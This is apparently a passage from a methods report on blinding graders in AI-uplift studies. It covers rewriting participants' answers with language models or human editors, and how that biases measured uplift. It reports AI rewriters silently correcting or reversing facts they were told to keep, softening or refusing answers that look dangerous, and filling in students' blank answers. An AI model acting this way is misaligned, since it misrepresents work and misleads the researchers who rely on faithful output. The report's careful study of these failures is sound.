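| Typed in a font resembling handwriting | 15.75 |

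The gap in scores between handwriting and ordinary type was nearly half a standard deviation. Most of it came from the score for developing the topic, rather than the separate score for English conventions, where visible errors ought to matter. A rubric with precise technical items should reduce this effect, but these results make it hard to assume the effect would disappear.

The font resembling handwriting removed the gap because it made graders read less carefully. Half of them complained that the font was hard to read, and others said they had graded on a general impression instead. Researchers should therefore try a common form on a few graders first, to check that they still read the answers carefully.

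Correcting the spelling raised the average by 0.8 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Russell and Tao rejected correction as a remedy because it changed what the students had written. In an uplift study that scores only technical content, correcting ordinary spelling would be acceptable, and may be desirable if one arm makes more typing mistakes. The exception is a technical term where one letter changes the meaning, such as "nitrite" written for "nitrate".

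Even verbatim copies need checking. After the copies had been compared with the originals twice, Russell and Tao checked a 3,524-word sample and still found three errors. Two of the errors were corrections of students' misspellings.

Training the graders may be an alternative to changing the text. Russell and Tao explained the effect to four further graders, showed them the same essays handwritten and typed, and asked them to think about what influenced their scores. Their average scores were 15.07 for handwritten essays and 15.22 for typed ones, effectively no gap. Revised training in the earlier Educational Testing Service study had reduced the gap by only about 25 percent. The benefit is uncertain because the more successful attempt had only four graders, but training takes little effort and can't alter an answer.

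The official sample essays in that study were all handwritten. One grader said she had applied different standards to typed essays and would have liked to see samples in both forms. Graders in an uplift study should practice on answers in the form they will be grading.

Researchers can let experts grade on screen or on paper, whichever they prefer. Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, found that reading essays on a screen instead of on paper had no effect on scores, though they again found a slight advantage for handwriting.

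### When no rewriting is needed

Rewriting is unnecessary when nobody has to judge prose, as with physical results, such as the cell cultures in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, or questions with an answer key. An answer key can also be used to give partial credit automatically. For questions with several correct options, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* also counted how many options a participant would have to add or remove to match the key.

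Researchers can sometimes turn part of a written task into this kind of question. If a rubric item asks for the right mass of salt, a box that accepts only a number and a unit gives no clue about who filled it in. But the box also tells participants that they need a mass, so it suits items where the hard part is getting the value right rather than realizing they need one.

If the score is meant to reflect whether someone could follow a participant's answer, tidying the answers would remove part of what the study measures. For harmless tasks, the researchers can give each original answer to a person who hasn't seen the task and ask them to follow it exactly as written. For the salt solution, the researchers would then measure the concentration in the bottle.

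## Rewriting answers with a language model or human editors

Templates and cleaning scripts don't change participants' wording, so removing cues from that wording requires a language model or a human editor. Researchers should limit what the model or editor may change and record every change.

### The procedure in order

The work has six steps:

1. A coordinator who will neither rewrite nor grade replaces each participant's name with a random code. The coordinator also removes dates, file properties and remarks about tools, such as "the chatbot suggested this".
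2. The coordinator shuffles the answers from both arms together, so that the rewriter never receives a batch from one arm.
3. The rewriter rewrites every answer in both arms under the same written instructions. With a language model, researchers keep the version and settings fixed and start a fresh conversation for each answer, so that details can't carry over from one to the next.
4. A text-comparison program or the editor logs each change, with the old wording beside the new. Researchers shouldn't rely on a language model's own account of its edits, which may be wrong.
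5. A second person checks each rewritten version against the original, using the list of what must not change.
6. The coordinator shuffles the rewritten versions again and releases them all at once, in one file format. The coordinator keeps the originals, the log and the key to the codes away from graders until grading ends.

Releasing all the answers to graders together matters because they may otherwise recognize a late answer by its timing, as they could have with the late plan in RAND's study.

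Clinical trials separate these roles similarly. *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), a resource from the industry groups ACRO and TransCelerate, recommends keeping the people who know the treatments apart from those who don't. *Comparison of efficacy of a 7-day versus a 14-day course*, the protocol for a trial of antibiotics in newborns, uses a two-part paper form to do this. Staff record outcomes on a detachable part identified only by a serial number. The person who judges whether a baby has relapsed receives only that part, and researchers later use the number to rejoin the two parts.

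### Why both arms need rewriting

Rewriting should cover both arms, even though the AI arm's answers contain most of the AI prose. Rewriting only those answers would give them a uniform style while the other arm's answers kept dozens of personal ones, and graders would soon learn to tell the arms apart.

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, the October 2026 peer-review study described earlier, rewrote AI-written sentences but not human reviews. The first of its two rewriting prompts cut the share of sentences with hedges such as "may" from 23.9 to 0.5 percent. If researchers rewrote only the treatment arm of an uplift study this way, a single "may" would suggest that an answer came from the control arm.

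Even with identical instructions, a language model won't edit both arms' answers equally. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) describes a detection method based on the premise that language models change human text more than AI text when they rewrite it. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) uses the same idea. In an uplift study, the control arm's answers would therefore tend to get more edits, and each edit could change a claim.

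Editing by a language model also makes human prose more like AI prose. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tested a detector on 936 human drafts before and after AI models edited them. The detector ranked an AI text as more likely to be AI-written than an unedited human draft 93.5 percent of the time. When the same AI texts were compared with drafts that the models had changed by 60 to 80 percent, the figure fell to 77.7 percent.

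The common style will therefore probably sound like AI in both arms. This is acceptable as long as graders suspect both arms equally, because an equal penalty barely affects the difference between their scores. Researchers should tell graders that a model rewrote every answer, so they don't treat AI-sounding prose as evidence about the participant.

### Three strengths of rewriting

A rewriter can lightly edit an answer, fully paraphrase it or extract its claims. Light editing fixes spelling, punctuation and grammar and removes stock phrases. A full paraphrase rewords every sentence in a fixed style. Extraction replaces the prose with a list of plain claims.

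Suppose a participant writes this invented answer about a saline buffer, a salt solution with phosphates that keep its acidity stable:

"for the buffer id put 8g salt in 100 ml water plus the phosphates, stir til its clear. should be ph 7.4 i think, check it"

A common recipe uses 8 g of salt per liter, so 100 ml needs only 0.8 g. The participant probably remembered the 8 but applied it to 100 ml instead of a liter. A faithful rewrite keeps this tenfold error, however much it changes the wording.

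| Strength | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Light editing | For the buffer, I'd put 8 g salt in 100 ml water, plus the phosphates, and stir till it's clear. It should be pH 7.4, I think. Check it. |
| Full paraphrase | To make the buffer, add 8 g of salt and the phosphates to 100 ml of water. Stir until the solution is clear. The pH should be 7.4, but this is uncertain. Check the pH. |
| Extraction | (1) 8 g of salt in 100 ml of water. (2) Add the phosphates. (3) Stir until clear. (4) pH 7.4, stated with doubt. (5) Check the pH. |

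A rewriter who knows the recipe could correct the mistake by writing "0.8 g" or "1 liter", and graders would then credit the participant with knowledge the answer didn't show. Even an accurate conversion could affect the score. "80 g per liter" means the same as "8 g in 100 ml", but a grader who knows the recipe is more likely to notice an 80 than a familiar 8. The log entry should show the quantities before and after rewriting, and the rewriter can note the suspected error there, where graders won't see it.

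Extracting claims into a list needs particular care. A grader could easily miss a wrong ratio if the list gave "salt: 8 g" and "water: 100 ml" as separate claims. An entry such as "phosphates: amounts missing" would reveal an omission that the grader might have overlooked.

The lightest treatment changes only how answers are displayed. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) showed evaluators pairs of AI answers in an identical display without rewriting them. It treated the comparison that included citations as secondary, because an answer's sources and citation style might reveal which company's system wrote it.

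Paraphrasing an answer can leave its structure intact. *SlopShape* (2026) tested whether programs could still identify AI-written commercial web posts after rewording. A program that used 176 structural features scored 97.0 out of 100 on the original posts and 96.1 on the reworded ones. It mistook 18 of 1,450 reworded AI posts for human writing, up from 9 before rewording. However, the score of a program that looked only at wording fell about as much, from 88.1 to 87.1, so the rewording may have been too mild to show what a thorough paraphrase would do.

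Extraction should hide the most, because little of the participant's phrasing or layout remains. It also requires the most judgment, since the rewriter has to decide what counts as a claim and which claims belong together. It suits a rubric of separate facts, but a rubric that scores reasoning needs full sentences. A sensible approach is to try light editing on pilot answers first and use a stronger rewrite only if graders can still tell which answers came from the AI arm.

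### How far two levels of rewriting reduced detection

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* used GPT-4o to rewrite text one sentence at a time with two prompts. The first, called style neutralization, is roughly a full paraphrase and removes hedges, the first person, formal openers and emphatic adjectives. The second, content canonicalization, is roughly a mild form of extraction. It works on the first prompt's output, allows only statements of fact, and removes evaluations and references to numbered sections or tables.

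The researchers then tested whether software could detect if the idea in a sentence came from a person, an AI or both. The table shows how RACE, the best existing detector on the original text, scored on reviews written with three families of models. The score is weighted F1, which has a maximum of 100 and falls with both missed and false identifications.

| Text | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
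| Original | 85.7 | 90.4 | 88.7 |
| After style neutralization | 75.9 | 75.1 | 70.6 |
| After content canonicalization | 65.9 | 66.9 | 54.6 |

Style neutralization lowered the detector's score by 10 to 18 points, and content canonicalization lowered it by another 8 to 16. The detector still beat a program that labeled every sentence human, which would score about 40 on the GPT reviews. Some of the remaining signal was in the content. About 83 percent of the AI's ideas were generic or already stated in the paper under review, compared with 40 percent of the human reviewers' ideas.

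Human graders may not lose as much accuracy as the detectors did. The researchers rewrote only the test sentences, so the detectors were not trained on rewritten text, and part of the drop may come from unfamiliar prose instead of lost cues. Graders who read dozens of rewritten answers could adapt. The detectors were also tested on identifying who had the idea, which is a different task from identifying who had AI help with an answer.

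GPT-4o didn't follow the prompts completely, either. Both prompts banned the passive voice, but 3.2 percent of sentences still used it at the first level and 8.9 percent at the second, compared with 13.9 percent before rewriting. The second prompt also banned suggestions, but the share of sentences with wording typical of suggestions fell only from 21.0 to 16.5 percent.

### What happens when a prompt asks for restraint

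van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, tested whether an instruction to preserve a writer's voice would limit how much a model changed. He gave 300 personal narratives to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with three prompts. One asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning. Another asked it to improve the story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. The third simply asked for a rewrite.

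He measured 13 features of style, such as contractions, commas and word length, and expressed each change in standard deviations. The average change was 1.11 with the "improve" prompt, 1.16 with the plain request to rewrite, and 0.76 with the voice-preserving prompt. The voice-preserving prompt reduced the change by 32 percent, but 85 percent of the features still moved in the same direction as before.

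The instruction worked better against additions than removals. It cut the increase in emotional words by more than half, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15 percent. The models also kept removing words such as "because" and "therefore". In a laboratory answer, this could delete the reason for a step, and some rubrics score those reasons.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. GPT-5.4 changed the narratives less under the ordinary "improve" prompt (0.60) than Claude (0.93) or Gemini (0.97) did when told to preserve the voice. But it hid the writers less well. Software matched 14.3 percent of GPT-5.4's "improved" versions to the right original using only style, compared with 1.7 percent of Claude's and 1.0 percent of Gemini's. Guessing would have matched 0.3 percent.

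These figures describe stories and short prompts, and van Nuenen did not give the models a list of things to leave alone. Si and colleagues gave their language model such a list when they normalized research proposals. Their prompt included a finished proposal as a style example, allowed changes only to wording and formatting, and required the model to keep every section, bracketed example, data source and method name. In a small test, expert judges then told AI proposals from human ones with 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing.

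Although the same prompt prohibited renaming models, it included an instruction to change any version of Claude to Claude 3.5 and any version of LLaMA to LLaMA-3. This may have been reasonable there, because an outdated model name has little to do with the quality of an idea and could hint at who wrote it. The equivalent in a laboratory procedure would be replacing an obsolete reagent with the current one. That would be a silent correction, in which the rewriter repairs a participant's error without recording it.

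Si and colleagues report checking only the human proposals for content changed by the rewrite. They could therefore have missed a rewrite that improved or damaged an AI proposal, so an uplift study should check the rewrites in both arms.

Normalizing the proposals could not show which ideas would work. Reviewers had rated the AI ideas as more novel, but when 43 researchers carried out ideas from both sources in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

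### Answers that a model may refuse or soften

A language model may refuse to rewrite text that looks dangerous, and in a misuse study the most detailed answers are likely to look the most dangerous. Losing those answers can bias the result even if the model treats both arms the same way.

In a hypothetical study, each arm has 50 answers. Ten in the AI arm and four in the control arm score 8, and all the others score 4. The means are 4.80 and 4.32, an uplift of 0.48. If the model refuses to rewrite half of the strong answers in each arm and those answers are dropped, the means fall to 4.44 and 4.17, and the uplift shrinks to 0.28.

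The FDA, the American drug regulator, advises checking completed trials for differences between arms in the amount and type of missing data. In an uplift study, the coordinator should count and report how many answers the rewriter refuses in each arm. Dropping the refused answers would keep the bias. Sending only those answers to a human editor would give them a distinctive style, and more of them would come from the AI arm. A better approach is to find a rewriter that accepts every pilot answer, or to switch to another rewriter for the whole task if the first refuses any answer.

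Softening is harder to catch than refusal because the model still returns an answer. It might replace an exact temperature with "a suitable temperature", or turn an instruction into a remark that specialists sometimes take that step. A grader would then mark the participant down for vagueness that the model introduced.

*ArtSeek* (2025) compared three AI systems on a harmless subject, describing paintings. Before people rated the descriptions, a separate language model, phi-4, rewrote them all in one neutral style. It was instructed to change only the wording and not to add, drop or hedge anything. The paper acknowledges that nothing except this instruction prevented phi-4 from softening a claim.

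Making one claim vaguer could have changed the order of two of the systems. On four little-known paintings, three raters gave ArtSeek an average of 3.67 out of 6 and GPT-5.5 an average of 3.50. If phi-4 had made one detail vaguer in one of ArtSeek's descriptions and each rater had taken off a point, ArtSeek's average would have fallen to 3.42, below GPT-5.5's. The researchers sensibly treated the two systems as tied on these paintings.

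The *ArtSeek* researchers chose phi-4 partly because it came from a different model family than the three systems. An uplift study should also avoid a rewriter related to the assistant it is testing. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* hypothesizes that a model edits its own text even less than text from other models. If so, a related rewriter would leave the AI arm's answers nearly untouched and make most of its changes in the control arm.

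A rewriting model related to the assistant may also make the same mistakes as the assistant. It would then tend to correct mistakes that control participants made on their own but leave those that other participants copied from the assistant. That would raise the control arm's scores and make the assistant look less helpful than it was.

Security further limits the choice of rewriter. Sending dangerous answers to a commercial service puts copies on another company's computers, so researchers may need to run a model on a machine with no internet connection. The change log quotes the answers, so it needs the same protection. A rewriter that corrects errors is also a security risk, because it can turn a participant's unworkable plan into a better one.

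### Human editors

Researchers can vet human editors in advance, and an editor who agrees to the work is unlikely to refuse to rewrite an answer partway through the study. But an editor may know too much or too little. An expert who reads "8 g in 100 ml" might type "0.8 g" without noticing, because people who know a recipe well tend to see what should be there. A layperson wouldn't make that correction but might misread a technical term, such as taking "make up to 100 ml" to mean making no more than 100 ml, when a biologist means adding water until the total volume is 100 ml.

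Similarly, a capable language model may be more likely to recognize and fix a faulty recipe, while a weak one may be more likely to misunderstand it.

Lay editors can rewrite everyday prose while mostly preserving its meaning. In *Fighting Authorship Linkability with Crowdsourcing* (2014), researchers paid crowdworkers to rewrite reviews so that software could not link them to their authors. Other crowdworkers compared 100 of the rewritten reviews with the originals and rated how well they kept the meaning. The average rating was 4.29 out of 5, and 87 percent were rated good or excellent. But lay raters might not notice if a rewrite got a quantity in a procedure wrong.

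A good compromise is an editor from a neighboring field, such as a chemistry technician for a biology task, who understands the terms but hasn't memorized the recipes. Whoever does the editing should keep to the list of what must not change, even where a number looks wrong, and follow three further rules:

- If a passage is unclear or has two possible meanings, copy it word for word.
- Don't look anything up or point out gaps.
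- Report suspected errors to the coordinator in a separate note.

Copying unclear passages will leave some of the participant's style in place, but that does less harm than inventing a meaning for them. The separate note lets experts record corrections they would otherwise be tempted to make in the text. Each editor should also receive a similar share of answers from both arms, or the editor's own style could become a cue to the arm.

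A further safeguard is double editing, in which two people rewrite the same answer independently and the coordinator compares the claims in the two versions. Where the claims differ, the coordinator goes back to the participant's own words. An expert and a layperson make a better pair than two experts because they tend to make different mistakes, whereas two experts could make the same repair, which the comparison would miss.

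Suppose 110 participants write one answer each, and human editors edit every answer twice. If each edit takes 45 minutes and comparing the two versions takes 20, the work would take about 200 hours and cost about $10,000 at $50 an hour. These figures are hypothetical, but for comparison, Si and colleagues paid $25 for each of 298 expert reviews, or about $7,450 in total. Rewriting with a language model costs far less, but someone still has to check the results. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, which covers 91,953 AI rewrites of abstracts, at least half of the rewrites kept every number, but the others may not have.

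### What clinical trials do with telltale records

Human editors read the original answers, so an editor who recognizes AI prose can guess which arm an answer came from. Even without meaning to, the editor might then make one arm's answers a little clearer than the other's.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they prepare files for endpoint committees. These expert panels read each patient's documents and decide whether the patient had the outcome the trial is counting, usually without knowing which treatment the patient received. Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible*, explain that blinding the committee isn't enough, because a researcher who knows the treatment may overstate or understate parts of an event when summarizing it, and this can sway the committee.

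Trials can reduce this risk by giving the committee original records with the revealing parts removed. In *Adjudication of a primary trial outcome*, the plan for judging cases of internal bleeding, each file contains doctors' and nurses' notes, test reports and most of the trial's forms. Staff remove patients' identities and leave out the forms on treatment assignment and dosing.

Medical records can reveal a patient's treatment. *COMMENCE trial (Comparing hypOtherMic teMperaturEs duriNg hemiarCh surgEry)* is the protocol for a study of how far to cool patients during heart surgery. An assistant who knows which treatment a patient received blacks out body temperatures and times on the heart-lung machine, so that the staff who care for the patient afterwards can't infer the treatment. The assistant seals an unaltered copy in an envelope. Surgeons also leave these details out of their dictated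 notes. Researchers could similarly ask participants in an uplift study not to mention their tools.

These precedents support removing text more than rewording it. The bleeding committee reads the doctors' own words, and the assistant with the surgical records has no sentences to improve. Uplift researchers can't rely on redaction alone, because the style of the whole answer may be a cue, but they can keep the editors' job similarly narrow by requiring a specific reason for each change.

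In a trial of blood transfusions for internal bleeding, no one could prepare an unbiased file for a committee, because everyone at a given hospital knew which treatment its patients received. Kahan and colleagues therefore changed what they measured, counting further bleeding only if doctors saw it during an internal examination instead of letting them judge from symptoms. This may have missed a few patients who were too ill to examine.

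Researchers can make a rubric more objective in the same way, for example by having graders check whether an answer gives 0.8 g of salt per 100 ml rather than whether it "describes the buffer adequately". Anyone can compare the two quantities with the original answer, whereas a judgment of adequacy depends partly on how the editor phrases the description.

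## How rewriting can correct errors or add them

A rewriter can change an answer's score by silently correcting a participant's mistakes or by adding new ones, called introduced errors. If a language model corrects a control participant's answer, that participant gets the AI help the study was meant to withhold, and the graders can't tell that the model made the correction.

### How a rewrite changes the facts

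Language models write by predicting likely text, and a mistake in a familiar procedure is usually less likely text than the correct version. A model can therefore drift toward the standard recipe even if nobody asks it to fix anything. These examples are invented:

| Change | Participant's words | Rewritten version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing an unlikely number with the usual one | 8 g salt in 100 ml water | Dissolve 0.8 g of salt in 100 ml of water. | Repairs a tenfold error |
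| Supplying a missing unit | warm the water to 40 | Warm the water to 40 °C. | Completes an incomplete answer |
| Resolving an ambiguity | add yeast and sugar, 5 g | Add 5 g of yeast and 5 g of sugar. | Earns credit for equal amounts |
| Dropping a negation | don't seal the tube while it's bubbling | Seal the tube while it is bubbling. | Reverses the instruction |
| Swapping a term | spin at 3000 rpm | Spin at 3,000 × g. | Roughly triples the force |

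In the centrifuge example, "rpm" means turns per minute, while "× g" means the force relative to gravity. In a centrifuge with a 10 cm radius, 3,000 rpm produces only about 1,000 × g.

Adding a missing unit or resolving an ambiguity feels like ordinary tidying, so an editor can easily miss that the change decides whether the answer meets a rubric item. An editor can also introduce an error by replacing an unusual number. If a participant halves the usual amount of sugar for a good reason, restoring the usual amount removes a point the participant had earned.

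In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave models short sets of facts, some deliberately false, and told them to turn the facts into sentences while preserving every value exactly. One set dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout changed the date to 1620, the real year.

Models can also fill in answers that students left out. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to transcribe students' calculus solutions before grading. When a student had left an answer box blank or nearly blank, the model sometimes wrote a full solution. Transcription can also introduce errors into a correct answer. In *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026), a study of university students' handwritten work, the prompt for a second round of grading therefore tells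 the model not to deduct points for transcription errors, such as "F = ma" transcribed as "F = m".

### How often models correct what they copy

The calculus study is the closest published parallel to rewriting answers before grading, because the mistakes were real and affected students' scores. GPT-4.1 mini occasionally corrected students' mathematics while transcribing it. Yu and colleagues then instructed it not to correct any mathematical or logical error, and corrections remained in fewer than 2 percent of samples.

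That rate is less reassuring than it sounds because it is a share of all samples, including those with no mistake to correct. If one sample in five had a mistake the model could recognize, a rate of 2 percent of all samples would mean that the model corrected 10 percent of those mistakes.

Models differ widely in how often they correct errors in text they are asked to copy. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled letters inside some words on a page and asked models to transcribe an image of the page. Gemini 3 Flash never restored the original word, while olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialized in reading documents, restored 58.6 percent. They gave the models no instructions for handling scrambled words, and a rewriter that receives typed text doesn't have to read an image, so its rates could be different. Still, the gap between models suggests that researchers should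 compare several rewriters before choosing one.

Researchers disagree about how faithfully models report claims that conflict with what they have learned. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents and had 22 model versions summarize them. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the models' existing knowledge or beliefs in one document and conflicted with them in the other. Every model version was less faithful to the conflicting documents, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Larger models tended to do worse. Among the Llama 3.1 models tested, the gap was 7.2 points for the smallest and 26.1 for the largest. This supports the worry that a more capable rewriter corrects more.

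Those gaps include refusals, hedges and added warnings as well as silent changes. A coordinator would notice a refusal but not a silent reversal of a claim. On safety-related documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6 percent of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3 percent of the time, while one version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed it 46.9 percent of the time.

Kochelka and colleagues found a much weaker effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, their nine models scored only 0.05 points lower for faithfulness on false facts than on true ones. Telling the models to treat the facts as authoritative and not correct them made almost no difference. The facts were about local Czech and Slovak subjects, and even the best model correctly classified a set as true, false or fictional only 54 percent of the time. Most of these models might well correct a standard buffer recipe more readily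 than an obscure local fact. But this can't fully explain the weak effect, because the largest models were nearly as faithful to facts they had classified as false.

A small average change can also hide rare but serious ones. If one output in 80 fell from 5 to 1 and the others stayed the same, the average would drop by only 0.05 points.

The two studies probably disagree largely because they used different material. Zahraei and colleagues included health misinformation and social bias, which developers train models to handle cautiously, while Kochelka and colleagues swapped names, places and dates. An error such as a wrong mass of salt is more like a wrong date than like misinformation or bias. In a misuse study, however, the most detailed answers may trigger the same caution as the misinformation did, so a rewriter that does well on harmless pilot answers could do worse on the real ones.

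### What happens when people ask only for polish

Models can change a text's meaning even when asked only to edit its language. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, written by university students in 2021, before ChatGPT came out. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise each essay under five instructions, including one that asked only for grammar edits. To measure the change, they converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Even the grammar edits shifted the essays' embeddings, and the models tended to shift different essays in the same direction.

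One student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit deleted "perhaps" and reversed the student's reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". A similar swap in a laboratory procedure could turn "add the acid to the water" into "add the water to the acid", a well-known safety mistake.

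The study is weaker evidence about grammar edits than its summary suggests. In the main results, the models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, and some of that feedback concerned the argument. Grammar edits shifted the essays' embeddings by 0.033 to 0.042 on one measure with the feedback and by 0.010 to 0.013 without it, so the feedback seems to account for most of the change. A change in wording can also shift an embedding even when the meaning stays the same. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example of a grammar edit that reversed a claim, but they did not count how many essays ended up making a different claim.

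Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, looked directly for added content. They took reviews that scientists had written for conferences between 2013 and 2017 and asked models to polish them. Three features of a prompt led models to add material:

- attaching the paper under review
- leaving out an explicit instruction to preserve technical content
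- allowing more words than the draft contained, which models tended to treat as a target

The researchers began with prompts that had all three features and removed the features one at a time. Gemini, a language model, then compared each polished review with its original and judged whether the polished version contained "any new technical information", ignoring additions to the summary of the paper.

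To check Gemini's judgments, two of the researchers independently read 50 pairs of reviews, 25 that Gemini had marked as containing new information and 25 that it had not. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and Gemini's judgments matched their final ones on 44 of the 50 pairs (88 percent). That is accurate enough to compare prompts, but not to establish that an individual answer contains nothing new. If all six errors were missed additions, about a quarter of the 25 reviews that Gemini had marked as having no new information did contain some.

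Some additions were substantial. One scientist had praised a paper's results and asked whether the researchers trained part of their system on small batches of data. The polished version added a recommendation to reject the paper, a request for more detailed experiments and criticism of the notation. The model's prompt did not include an instruction to preserve the content.

In an uplift study, the equivalent of attaching the paper is showing the rewriting model the task, a sample answer or the rubric, any of which would reveal what an answer lacks. Even the list of what must not change could reveal this, because an entry such as "whether there is a tube without yeast" suggests that a good answer has one. It is safer to give the model general rules, such as keeping every number, unit, condition and negation, and to reserve the item-by-item list for the person who checks the result.

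For their main dataset, Saha and colleagues also discarded any polished review more than 1.25 times as long as the original. A similar limit would exclude heavily padded answers, but it would still let a rewriter add 25 words to a 100-word procedure, which is enough to supply a control the participant left out.

### How far essays and reviews can stand in for protocols

Rewritten essays and reviews help show what can go wrong, but they can't provide error rates for laboratory protocols. An opinion essay has few quantities and no answer key. A review is more technical, but Saha and colleagues looked for added information, so they could have missed a dropped negation. Embeddings would be even less suitable for checking a protocol, because changing 8 g to 0.8 g barely changes what the text is about.

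Protocols might be easier to rewrite faithfully, since they are mostly short instructions and explicit values that a model can copy. But a single wrong character can make a step fail, and a model has often seen the correct value many times in training, so it might replace a participant's wrong value with the correct one.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models edit real documents from 52 fields and reverse each edit, then compared the results with the originals. One field was cooking, where recipes resemble laboratory protocols in their quantities, units and ordered steps. The three best models lost between 3 and 6 percent of a document's content after one edit and its reversal, and about a quarter on average after ten such round trips.

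About 80 percent of the loss came from a few round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. The others left documents nearly intact. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly corrupted it. A wrong value is harder to spot than a missing step, and checking only that every step is still there would miss much of the damage.

These edits were far more demanding than style normalization. For example, models had to split an accounting ledger into several files and merge it again, with irrelevant documents alongside. Models did better on local changes than on restructuring, and GPT-5.4 preserved short documents better than long ones. Lightly editing a one-page answer should therefore do less damage than these figures suggest, and should be safer than extracting its claims into a list.

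### What the changes do to measured uplift

A simple model shows how corrections and introduced errors affect the result. Suppose every rubric item in an answer is either right or wrong. Let *p* be the true share of items that are right, *f* the share of wrong items that the rewriter silently corrects, and *b* the share of right items that it makes wrong. Graders then see the right items that survived, plus the wrong ones that the rewriter repaired:

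observed share = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The same expression can be written as *f* + *p*(1 − *b* − *f*). If *f* and *b* are equal in both arms, the separate *f* cancels when one arm is subtracted from the other:

observed uplift = true uplift × (1 − *b* − *f*)

This hypothetical example has a true uplift of 0.20. The rewriter makes 2 percent of right items wrong in both arms (*b* = 0.02), and only the rate of silent correction varies.

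| Silent correction | AI arm | Control arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 10 percent in both arms | 0.628 | 0.452 | 0.176 |
| 5 percent in AI arm, 20 percent in control arm | 0.608 | 0.512 | 0.096 |
| 20 percent in AI arm, 5 percent in control arm | 0.668 | 0.422 | 0.246 |

Correcting mistakes at the same rate in both arms shrinks the uplift because the control arm has more of them. Correcting 10 percent of each arm's mistakes adds 0.06 to the control arm's score but only 0.04 to the AI arm's. The ratio of the AI arm's score to the control arm's falls from 1.50 to 1.39.

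Unequal correction rates can distort the measured uplift much more than equal ones. If the rewriter corrects 5 percent of mistakes in the AI arm and 20 percent in the control arm, the measured uplift falls by more than half, and it would disappear if the control arm's rate reached 36 percent. If the AI had no effect and both arms had a true score of 0.50, rates of 5 and 20 percent would make the AI appear to lower scores by 0.075.

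Errors that the rewriter adds affect the measured uplift in the same way. If the rewriter corrects 10 percent of mistakes in both arms but makes 10 percent of correct items wrong in the control arm and 2 percent in the AI arm, the measured uplift rises to 0.208. Recruiting more participants would not remove any of these biases and would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

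Real rubric items are less uniform than this. A rewriter is more likely to correct a well-known constant than an obscure setting, and one altered quantity can affect several items. The formula is still useful for judging whether the values of *f* and *b* measured in an audit are large enough to matter.

### Which arm gets more corrections

Which arm gets more corrections is an empirical question, and there are plausible reasons to expect either result.

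Rewriting probably corrects more errors in the control arm than in the AI arm. The control arm's answers tend to be rougher, and language models change human prose more than AI prose, as an earlier section described, so they have more opportunities to alter a claim. Control participants are also more likely to make textbook mistakes that any good model recognizes. The AI arm's mistakes have often already passed through a language model, so those that remain may be the kind that models tend to miss.

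A rewriter can correct a number only if the participant gave one. An answer that says "add some salt" has no quantity to correct, while an AI-arm answer with twenty exact quantities has twenty that could be corrected. AI-arm participants also make copying slips, such as typing 8 for 0.8, which are easy to notice and fix when the rest of the procedure is correct. A control participant's misunderstanding may affect the whole answer, and changing one step would then make it contradict the others.

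Rewriting can also introduce errors at different rates in different arms. In the transcription tests by Lee and colleagues, scrambled words made some models misread the intact words around them, with error rates up to 7.3 times as high as on clean pages. If something similar happens with typed text, rewriting will introduce more errors in an arm with more typing mistakes. The AI arm's answers also tend to be longer, which gives a rewriter more chances to introduce errors.

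Researchers therefore need a separate estimate of both rates for each arm, based on the kinds of mistakes its participants actually make.

### How silent corrections can trigger or hide an alert

Errors of this size could change a safety decision when a result is close to a preset threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 gives an example from the trial in which experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Before the trial, Anthropic decided that either of two results would count as an important sign of growing capability: an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the AI arm, or a mean score more than twice the control arm's. The AI arm averaged 5.8 critical failures and scored 1.97 times as high as the control arm, so it met neither threshold.

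Anthropic does not report rewriting these protocols, but a rewriter could have changed the result. The protocols averaged 5.8 critical failures, 1.3 above the first alert level, so silently correcting slightly more than 22 percent of the failures would have been enough to set off the alert. If the rewriter had also introduced a failure in 2 percent of the places where a protocol had none, it would have had to correct about 27 percent.

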